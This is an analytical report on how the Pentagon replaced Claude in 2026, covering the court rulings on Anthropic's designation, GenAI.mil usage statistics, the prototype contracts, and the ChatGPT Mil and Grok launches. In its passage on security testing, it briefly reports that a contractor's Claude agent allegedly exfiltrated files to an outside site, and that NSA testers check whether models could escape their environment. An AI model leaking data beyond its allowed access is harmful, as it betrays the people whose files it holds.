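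Many users thought Claude was the better product. One IT contractor told Reuters that it was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. An official said staff were complying with the order because "no one wants to end their career over this". Reuters spoke mainly to people who disliked the order, and they may not represent the whole department. A senior official agreed that developers were frustrated but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

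Michael described the users' reaction very differently in September. He said people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI and xAI had six months to improve their models. But a fast model can still give inconsistent answers, and the Pentagon has not published test results that would confirm either account.

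The war gave staff a better reason to hesitate, because changing a familiar tool during an air campaign risks errors in intelligence that commanders need the same day. The Pentagon kept using Claude for operations against Iran after blacklisting Anthropic. Nobody has published enough to show how much of the seven months went to security reviews, software work, wartime caution and deliberate delay.

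### How long the swap took

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth orders a six-month phase-out | February 27 | 0 |
| Formal determination | March 3 | 4 |
| Agreements with eight companies | May 1 | 63 |
| Replacement models still in testing | June 8 | 101 |
| Six-month deadline | August 27 | 181 |
| Michael says about 90 percent has moved | September 10 | 195 |
| Michael's target for finishing | September 30 | 215 |
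| Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic products | October 5 | 220 |

The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline for replacing Claude on classified networks by 39 days, so the replacement took about a fifth longer than planned. If the 180 days ran from the formal determination on March 3, the overrun was 36 days.

If the Pentagon's statement that it has stopped using Anthropic's AI tools is true, it stopped no later than October 5. A spokesperson made the statement in answer to a BBC question but did not say on which day use had stopped (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline). Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. If both accounts are right, the last use came between 213 and 220 days after the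 order.

Maven may have switched over much sooner. On September 10, Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". If he meant at least two months, Palantir had finished by about July 10, within 133 days of the order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about that long to reach Palantir's secret-level platform after its public release in 2024. In 2026, however, Palantir had to convert software that people were already using as well as add a model.

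The BBC's sources cast some doubt on Michael's claim, describing Claude as still widely used and built into Maven, though the article does not make clear whether Maven still used it in the final week. Some of these people had left the government, and one knew Maven from a demonstration earlier in the year, so their information may have been out of date. Michael was better placed to know, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was responsible for the switch, so he had a strong reason to present it as quick and successful. Palantir might have moved most functions to other models while a few older workflows still used Claude, but no source reports this.

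Michael did not say what the 90 percent was a percentage of. If he was counting usage, and Maven accounted for most of it, the department could have reached 90 percent with dozens of smaller systems still on Claude. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10 percent might have included some of the most heavily used. The figure shows that the official in charge considered the job nearly done, but it is too vague to measure the pace of the work.

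It is also unclear whether the Pentagon stopped using Claude altogether. The Pentagon gave the same October statement to MeriTalk, which published it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But Michael's answer was narrower when CNBC asked him on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said, "Not for sort of war activities," and also ruled out supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to support.

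Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding and fixing software weaknesses, may be an exception. A source told the BBC that Pentagon staff had used Mythos models throughout the dispute. Freedom Bunker reports that in May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. The evidence supports an estimate of about seven months to replace Claude in its main military work, though some other use may be continuing.

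These figures do not show how long after public release the military began using the replacement models, because Michael did not identify the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that Maven now uses.

### The court cases

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, the day Hegseth's six-month deadline ran out, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco set aside the first designation. The law behind it applies to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a company enforcing contract limits in good faith was not one. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In her ruling, she called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join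 Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The ruling did not return Claude to the Pentagon's networks. Lin issued a permanent injunction, but the second designation stayed in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

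On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, as the law uses the term, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the government did not have to prove a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor for enforcing contract terms it disliked, even lawful ones.

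The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

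The court also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. A review might have shortened the replacement by letting Claude stay in systems where the disputed limits would never matter, such as one that summarizes maintenance records. But the review would also have taken time, and the court accepted the delay and expense as reasons to avoid it.

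Officials said in December 2025 that Claude would join GenAI.mil, but the dispute derailed that plan too, Vincent reports. The two sides could not agree on terms, and a faster security review would not have helped. Amazon had held approval to offer Claude for sensitive unclassified data since June 2025, so accreditation was not the main obstacle.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).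 Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

A victory for Anthropic would remove the legal bar but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again. If it did, Palantir and the department's developers would have to adapt and test the workflows they had just rebuilt for other models.

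## From service chatbots to GenAI.mil

The dispute over Claude concerned classified networks, but most of the Pentagon's AI users work on unclassified ones. Michael said this was why he was introducing new tools there first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

These users have had GenAI.mil, the department-wide portal, since December 2025. Many already had an approved chatbot, because the armed services had been running their own since 2024. Dating unclassified access from GenAI.mil's opening therefore overstates the wait by about 18 months.

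### The services' own chatbots

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the unclassified NIPRNet, in June 2024. According to the laboratory's announcement, staff logged in with their military identity cards, and neither they nor their units paid to use it. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the end of 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT ran. They reportedly included customized versions of Gemini and Claude, but the lag between model release and military use cannot be calculated without version names.

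The Army began work on its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in the autumn of 2023 and deployed it the following spring, according to the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. It drew on Army doctrine and training materials and ran on both NIPRNet and SIPRNet, the secret network. CamoGPT could have preceded Claude as the first frontier AI system on a secret network, but it is unclear whether it was on SIPRNet before November 2024 or used a frontier model.

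The Army counted 75,000 CamoGPT users. An engineer on the project said in WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials* that about 4,000 people used it on a given day. If the two figures date from about the same time, about one user in 19 was active on a typical day.

In May 2025 the Army introduced a third tool, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which runs on software from the company Ask Sage. It lets staff choose among models from several developers, and by January 2026 it offered more than 23 models. Use was free for 30 days and then required a subscription priced in tokens, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an article that Army staff generated with the workspace. A later contract opened the workspace to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands.

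The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks a month before introducing the workspace. NIPRGPT had an authority to operate, as the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirms, but the Army was free to reject another service's approval. Chiulli, the Army official who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a survey had shown soldiers were using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk. He also thought NIPRGPT's guidance to users was unclear.

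The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* that the early government chatbots lacked features of the new workspace. The Army may therefore have wanted to move soldiers to its own product as well as protect its data.

The arrival of GenAI.mil led the Air Force to close NIPRGPT sooner than planned. It had intended to close the chatbot during 2026, but in December 2025 it told users that the service would shut down on December 31, when the current contract ended. Users had about three weeks to move, compared with the six months the Pentagon later gave itself to replace Claude. The Air Force provided no tool for exporting their work, and chat histories would disappear, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The Air Force conceded in its memo that GenAI.mil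 "may not meet every specific need".

The other services reacted differently, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). The Marine Corps began to drop its older tools. The Army kept the Ask Sage workspace for general use and returned CamoGPT to research, while the Coast Guard continued improving its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, alongside the new portal.

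### The launch in December 2025

Michael announced GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, and promised that three million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025), he said the department had had "very little to show in the way of AI" for five years. His statement did not account for NIPRGPT, which 700,000 people had used.

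The portal opened with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. It combines Gemini models, tools for building agents, and a search engine for an organization's own files, and it runs on Google's commercial cloud under an IL5 authorization. Google Cloud (2025) listed summarizing policy handbooks and extracting key terms from contract documents among the expected uses, and said Google would never train its public models on the Pentagon's data.

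Gemini for Government can ground its answers in Google Search as well as in a user's own documents. The War Department (2025) claimed that this "dramatically reduces" hallucinations but published no error rates. Some service members worried instead that including search results by default would make the answers less reliable.

Hegseth told the whole department to start using GenAI.mil at once. In a memo from the same day, published in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025), he wrote that AI should be in everyone's "battle rhythm every single day".

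### Gemini versions on GenAI.mil

The version of Gemini that staff received on the first day is unknown, because neither the Pentagon nor Google named it in the launch announcements. Google had launched Gemini 3 three weeks earlier, on November 18 (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon Adds Google's Gemini 3.1 Models To GenAI.Mil Platform*). If GenAI.mil opened with Gemini 3 Pro, the availability lag was 21 days, but if it opened with the previous generation, Gemini 2.5, the lag was several months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that staff would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day", which doesn't identify the version because businesses also use older models.

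The record is better for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released to commercial customers in February 2026. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said in late April that GenAI.mil users were getting it "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The platform's users had already been using a preview for several weeks. Counting from the preview would cut the lag to perhaps four or five weeks. The eight-week lag for the full release is nearly double the 30 days the Pentagon now wants.

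On April 27 the Pentagon announced Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper model (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). Google had released Flash to the public in December, about four months earlier. (Jain lists it as 3.1 Flash, which would be a newer model with a shorter lag.) A single update can therefore bring one model to the portal quickly and another slowly.

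Dahut attributed Google's speed to the design of its cloud, which she said lets the company get its commercial software accredited faster. Google uses software controls to separate government data within its commercial cloud, while some competitors maintain physically separate data centers for government customers. Her explanation is plausible because Google does not have to deploy each new model in a separate facility.

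But three months before Dahut spoke, Microsoft had offered GPT-5.2 to classified users, about five weeks after the model's release. Microsoft does run separate government clouds, so separate data centers evidently do not rule out a fast update.

### How many people used it

Officials and Google have released user totals piecemeal, in speeches, press releases and social media posts.

| Date | Reported users | Given by |
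|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 500,000 after one week | Google |
| January 2026 | 1 million after about a month | Google |
| Early February | 1.1 million | Pentagon |
| March 10 | 1.2 million | Press reports |
| April 23 | 1.2 million and 1.3 million | Two Pentagon officials |
| May 22 | 1.3 million | Michael's office |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | Michael |
| June 23 | More than 1.6 million | CDAO |
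| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Stanley |
| August 31 | More than 1.7 million | Pentagon |
| September 24 | More than 2 million in one week | Pentagon official |

Most of these figures are running totals of unique users. The CDAO (2026) made this explicit in June when it wrote that over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil. But eleven days earlier, Michael had said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Constantin probably got the figure for daily users from that statement.

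Staff have sent far too few prompts, or requests typed into the system, for 1.5 million people to be using it daily. They had sent 40 million by March 10, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*, and more than 57 million by May 22, according to a post from Michael's office relayed by CDO Magazine (2026). That averages about 350,000 a day since the launch. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million in 38 days.

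The two totals also suggest that activity fell after March 10, even though the number of users was still rising. Staff sent about 440,000 prompts a day up to that date and about 230,000 a day from then until May 22. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the post could have been some weeks old by May 22 and Engadget's figure covered only "unique" prompts.

The September figure is even harder to interpret. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported it less than four weeks after the Pentagon had counted just over 1.7 million users in total. Even if all of them had used the portal that week, it would have needed almost 300,000 new users to reach two million. The portal had added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, which may have attracted some. But Harper put the number of heavy users that month at only about half a million. The official may have been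 counting visits, or citing a running total that passed two million that week.

Michael's starting figure is doubtful too. He put the number of AI users in December 2025 at only 80,000, which implies nearly twentyfold growth since, but NIPRGPT alone had attracted almost nine times that many people by then. He may have meant active users, but if so he was comparing them with a cumulative total. Some of GenAI.mil's first million users must have been people who had lost access to NIPRGPT or had tried another service's chatbot, so they were not new to AI.

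### Orders to switch

Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov in April that the growth had been "organic" because the department did not tell people how to use AI. But Hegseth had ordered everyone, in a message quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that all the military branches except the Coast Guard had made the portal their standard AI platform by early February. On the day of Kliger's interview, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary for science and technology, said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything onto the portal, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

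An order to use the portal affects the number of unique users more than it affects almost any other measure of use. A sailor who logs in once because of the Navy's April 30 deadline and never returns adds as much to the total as a planner who works in the portal all day. The total rose by about 100,000 in the six weeks before April 23 and by about 200,000 in the seven weeks after it. The Navy's deadline may have caused some of the faster growth, but Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at almost the same time.

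By March, only 26,000 people, or about 2 percent of users, had completed a training course, though later sessions were fully booked. In June, Michael said 50,000 had signed up and there was still a waiting list.

### What people used it for

Most of the reported uses are office work. Michael said in June that he had in mind average employees, not "the warfighters in Central Command". His examples were writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Glassman said that a short-staffed team had used the portal to write what it called its best report in five years. At the Defense Logistics Agency, a laboratory director cut the time needed to draft statements of work "from weeks to hours", which helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding.

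Nine writers at the XVIII Airborne Corps took six weeks to produce an exercise order for US Southern Command's region in Latin America, a task closer to military planning. They were four to six times as fast as usual, and they saved even more labor, because the Pentagon said the usual staff was much larger. But the Pentagon has not said how large, or whether anyone compared the order's quality with that of earlier ones. Even without AI, a few hand-picked planners might have been faster than a large staff.

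An AI agent cut a cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, according to Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. He said in November 2026 that his team had built the agent alongside the soldiers in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and then had the division's cyber officers help spread it. The team also built an agent for the White House's World Cup task force that shortened a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

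MeriTalk's report of his remarks does not identify the platform behind the cyber agent. Hetrick's team works with GenAI.mil, Maven and the War Data Platform, the Pentagon's shared data system, so the saving may not have come from GenAI.mil. Even if it did, the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary user can do, because specialists built the agent on the spot for people whose work they could watch.

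All these figures come from officials who were promoting the tools, and the department probably left out attempts that saved no time. Glassman said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs and Microsoft Word. That is a fair point about the department as a whole, but the corps could measure the gain on a single task by giving the same planning problem to two similar teams, only one of them with GenAI.mil, and comparing their times and results.

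### Complaints from users

The first users had mixed feelings. A senior enlisted leader told DefenseScoop in December that the portal "literally just showed up one day" in an email, with no training and no answers to people's concerns. He decided not to use it for now. A reservist was surprised that his superiors had said so little about it, and thought people should know that the answers might be inaccurate and their queries might not be private. Others liked it for memos, slides and award nominations but doubted that it could do much more.

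BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* quotes a defense official who called the portal "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". "Stovepiped" means that the products do not connect, so work done in one is hard to use in another. The Pentagon has since added ChatGPT and Grok, which gives people a choice of models but does not solve the problem of connecting them to the rest of a person's work.

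In September another official, who pays for a private Claude subscription, told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home. This is a rough estimate from one anonymous person, who may have had only the most suitable tasks in mind, and it compares two whole working environments. Some of the difference may come from Claude, but the official blamed the restrictions around GenAI.mil. Users cannot reach it from an email inbox or build agents with it, and it has no API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model.

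Getting new models sooner would not have helped this official much. Even if GenAI.mil received a new version of Gemini on the day of its public release, staff would still have to copy text between the portal and their email by hand, which would limit what they could get done.

### The 100,000 agents

The official's complaint about agents seems to conflict with the Pentagon's own figures. Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil on March 10, 2026, and by late April Glassman said staff had built 100,000 agents with it.

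The two probably use the word "agent" differently. In Agent Designer, a user describes a repetitive task in ordinary language and the software creates an assistant for it, with little or no programming. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) gives examples such as drafting notes to read before a meeting or breaking a large project into a checklist with deadlines. Many of the 100,000 agents may be little more than saved instructions that a user can rerun.

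Software developers usually use "agent" to mean a more powerful program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on the answers in other systems. It might read incoming email, look up a part number in a supply database and file a request. That normally requires an API and permission to access the other systems. Without them, the official could build an assistant inside the portal but not the kind of agent that makes the home computer so productive. The official may also not have known about Agent Designer.

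The number of agents is a poor measure of their use. Michael's office counted more than 870,000 agent sessions by May, an average of fewer than nine for each of at least 100,000 agents, and some agents were presumably used far more than others. The reported totals are also inconsistent. In June the CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but about a week later Stanley put the number at more than 100,000, according to Edwards.

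Some staff had better tools for building agents before GenAI.mil existed. The Army's CamoGPT offered an API and let users define their own tools, according to its listing on Tradewind, the Pentagon's marketplace for AI products. An Army developer who moved from CamoGPT to GenAI.mil could have had a newer model but no way to connect it to anything else.

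## The 2025 contracts and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok

The Pentagon had set out to buy more capable agents before GenAI.mil opened. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". A CDAO official said this work would go beyond the language models the department already had (Breaking Defense, *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025).

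Three of the four companies later put a chatbot on GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini was available when the portal opened in December 2025. ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, more than 13 months after their makers signed their agreements. That interval is a poor measure of the lag, because the agreements were for prototypes and may not have covered the chatbots.

The Pentagon had also been slow to sign. The CDAO's Task Force Lima began assessing generative AI in mid-2023 and endorsed it in December 2024, with technical guardrails and procedural precautions. The first of the four agreements followed six months later.

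### A $200 million ceiling and $2 million committed

All four were prototype "other transaction" agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) explains that the Pentagon uses these legally binding agreements to fund research and prototypes without following all the rules of ordinary contracts. They let the department try a technology before deciding whether to buy it on a large scale.

The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but at signing it had legally committed, or obligated, far less. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, with $1,999,998, or 1 percent, obligated. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same two sums for each of the other three agreements. Across all four, the Pentagon had committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

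The July notice lists Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, but does not mention xAI. The CDAO named xAI as the remaining recipient on the same day, so xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

Some reporters treated the contract ceilings as planned spending. Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’* said the department was "set to spend nearly a billion dollars". Breaking Defense noticed that the Pentagon had obligated only a small amount, but it still contrasted OpenAI's agreement with big technology contracts that spread a headline sum over many years and guarantee little of it, because the Pentagon expected OpenAI's work to finish by July 2026.

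OpenAI's agreement now resembles those contracts. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal awards, shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. The total obligation was still about $2 million. The entry lists a potential value of $1,999,999, one dollar more than at signing. The $200 million figure appears only where the entry reproduces the original announcement.

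The Pentagon may have committed more since March, and it can also pay OpenAI through other contracts. In October 2025, US Cyber Command awarded the company $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is 75 percent more than the Pentagon is known to have committed under its more famous agreement with the company.

### What the companies were to deliver

The official notices give all four companies the same task in nearly the same words. They were to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", which could mean almost anything. The companies' own plans were a little more specific:

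- OpenAI expected to work on administration, including health care for service members and their families, data about purchasing programs, and cyber defense, according to a company statement quoted by The Washington Times.
- Anthropic planned working prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, and help in anticipating how adversaries might use AI.
- Google was to provide access to its AI chips, its agent software and its air-gapped systems for secret and top-secret data, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*.
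- xAI promised national security customers custom models for classified environments and help from engineers with clearances, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reports. It made this offer to government customers in general, so the promise may not have been part of the agreement.

xAI's role was the least clear. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon to explain xAI's scope of work and how the department planned to use Grok, which had produced antisemitic posts days before the award. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months.

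No public source describes a finished prototype from any of the four agreements. Prototypes may exist, especially on classified networks, but $2 million per company would not pay for a large system.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT Mil came out of OpenAI's agreement. The Department of War release on its launch describes it as "the adoption phase of an enterprise partnership" established in 2025, which suggests it did. But OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists its pilot program with the CDAO separately from the plan to put ChatGPT on the portal.

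The amount of money supports the same conclusion as OpenAI's list. $2 million is about 67 cents for each of the three million people ChatGPT Mil is meant to serve, so either another contract paid for the service or OpenAI charged very little for it.

### ChatGPT Mil

OpenAI had a government product well before it joined the portal. It announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot tailored for US agencies, in January 2025, according to R&D World. That June it made ChatGPT Gov part of OpenAI for Government, the initiative it launched alongside the Pentagon agreement. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has explained how much of ChatGPT Gov went into ChatGPT Mil.

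On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would deploy a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. It gave no launch date, and neither did the Department of War's release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

Work on a version for controlled unclassified information began that same month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The 203 days between the announcement and the launch are therefore a reasonable estimate of the preparation time, which is unusual for an interval that starts with a press release.

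*OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported on June 16 that OpenAI expected to launch in two or three weeks. The launch came 11 weeks after the report. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has publicly explained the delay.

The Pentagon's security reviewers had approved Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, for sensitive unclassified data in 2024. But ChatGPT needed its own approval because it is a complete application with user accounts, stored files and shared projects. OpenAI said ChatGPT would run on "authorized government cloud infrastructure" but did not name the cloud, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Microsoft's earlier approval OpenAI could reuse.

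### Security testing by DISA and the NSA

A former defense official who had helped test models for GenAI.mil told Nextgov/FCW that preparing one was "arduous". The team has to find enough computing capacity, keep track of users and their individual security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it to do. DISA builds this environment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

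A break-in could expose material from many offices at once, because people store documents in ChatGPT's files and projects. A model with tools to run code or open web pages could also leak files itself by sending them to an outside site, as the Accenture contractor's Claude agent allegedly did.

The Pentagon also had to keep the product apart from OpenAI's public service. A current defense official told Nextgov/FCW that controlled information "cannot be on a commercial model", so the developers built a separate version. OpenAI says data from GenAI.mil stays in the government environment and does not train its public models.

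The former official was describing the process in general, and nobody has published how long each part took for ChatGPT or when it received IL5 accreditation. The accreditation date would help to explain the summer delay. If DISA accredited ChatGPT Mil in June, most of the remaining time probably went to chips, user accounts or unfinished features, and a quicker security review would have made little difference. Accreditation in late August would make testing the more likely cause.

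A dispute over terms of use probably did not cause the delay. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's new AI strategy, in January 2026, called for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days. In February OpenAI described its safeguards on GenAI.mil as "supporting all lawful uses". OpenAI and the Pentagon therefore seem to have settled the terms of use, the issue that kept Claude off the portal, before work on ChatGPT Mil was far along.

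### Grok for Government

xAI launched Grok for Government on July 14, 2025, the day it announced its Pentagon agreement. The offer included Grok 4, according to GovConWire's *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches Grok For Government*. Five months later, Ashraf (2025), in *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk’s xAI To Power Military AI Platform*, reported that the Pentagon would build Grok into GenAI.mil and was aiming for an initial deployment in early 2026. On January 12 Hegseth announced that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would give users access to it.

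Users did not get Grok on GenAI.mil until August 31. That morning, before the Pentagon announced the launch, Nextgov/FCW reported that officials had signed an agreement in about December to bring xAI's tool to the portal but had not announced its deployment. By August the supplier's name had changed, and the Pentagon called the product Starshield AI's Grok for Government.

| | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
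| Prototype agreement | June 16, 2025 | July 14, 2025 |
| Announcement for GenAI.mil | February 9, 2026 | By December 22, 2025 |
| Forecast launch | Early July 2026 | Early 2026 |
| Actual launch | August 31, 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
| Time from agreement to launch | 441 days | 413 days |
| Time from announcement to launch | 203 days | At least 252 days |

If "early 2026" meant by the end of March, Grok was five months late. The reasons are even less clear than in ChatGPT's case because no source gives the date when work on the military version began. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that xAI also had a deal to run Grok on the Pentagon's classified cloud. The two projects may have competed for the same engineers and testers.

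The shared launch day could be a coincidence, but the Pentagon may have held back one product until the other was ready. In that case, the product it held back was ready some time before August 31, and its interval is longer than the work took.

Google and xAI signed the same kind of agreement on the same day. Gemini became available on GenAI.mil 148 days later and Grok after 413 days, so the form of the contract cannot explain the difference. Google already had a commercial cloud with an IL5 authorization, while xAI was two years old and had only just set up a government business. The Pentagon also chose to open the portal with Gemini alone, for reasons that are not public.

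### Undisclosed model versions

The Pentagon's launch announcements describe features but don't name model versions. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up for a particular task. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use ChatGPT Mil for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms.

Grok offers customizable workspaces, reusable "playbooks" and three reasoning modes (auto, fast and expert), according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The mode names do not identify the underlying model, because a company can keep them when it replaces the model. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by Lopez from the Pentagon's news service, lists the same features and does not give a model version.

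Neither the availability lag nor the version gap can be calculated for either product. If the military's Grok still ran Grok 4, which xAI was offering to government customers by July 14, 2025, the lag was at least 413 days, but if it ran a model xAI released in August 2026, the lag was less than a month.

The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the name of each model and the date of each update. Asking the chatbot would be unreliable, because language models often misidentify their own version.

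Even with a current model, ChatGPT Mil could lag behind the public service in features. The Pentagon said it would add features over time, so some were missing at launch. For a user who needs one of them, its absence may matter more than the age of the model.

### A mistaken report in July

On July 6, 2026, eight weeks before the launch, Edwards reported, citing Defense One, that GenAI.mil "already hosts capabilities" from seven companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, at IL6 and IL7. But the portal worked at IL5 and offered only Google's products, and the same article said that ChatGPT was still to come.

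The mistake probably came from the Pentagon's May 1 announcement about classified networks, which listed eight companies, including all seven of these, and the same levels. Someone probably took the list of companies with agreements for classified networks and applied it to the department's best-known AI product. Stanley, whose speech Edwards was covering, had said only that the department was "looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels".

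A researcher who relied on the July sentence would have placed ChatGPT on a classified network and dated its arrival at least 56 days too early, making the interval from announcement to launch 147 days or less instead of 203.

The word "capabilities" should have raised doubts, because it doesn't name a specific product that people can log in to. An article that describes a product as already in place in one paragraph and as planned in another needs checking against the original announcement.

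### Office work and combat

The Pentagon intends ChatGPT Mil for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov/FCW that US Northern Command, which defends North America, could use it to plan disaster relief with civilian agencies. Logistics staff could use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or draft transportation requirements. The Pentagon's examples for Grok were supply-chain management and market research by purchasing staff.

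A defense official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. The Pentagon has not published a test comparing them on military documents.

Some of the suggested uses of ChatGPT may conflict with Navy rules. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who named human resources as one of the fields where ChatGPT could help. But Navy guidance bars personally identifiable information and protected health information from GenAI.mil, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Under that guidance, a Navy clerk could ask ChatGPT to explain the leave policy but could not upload a sailor's personnel file.

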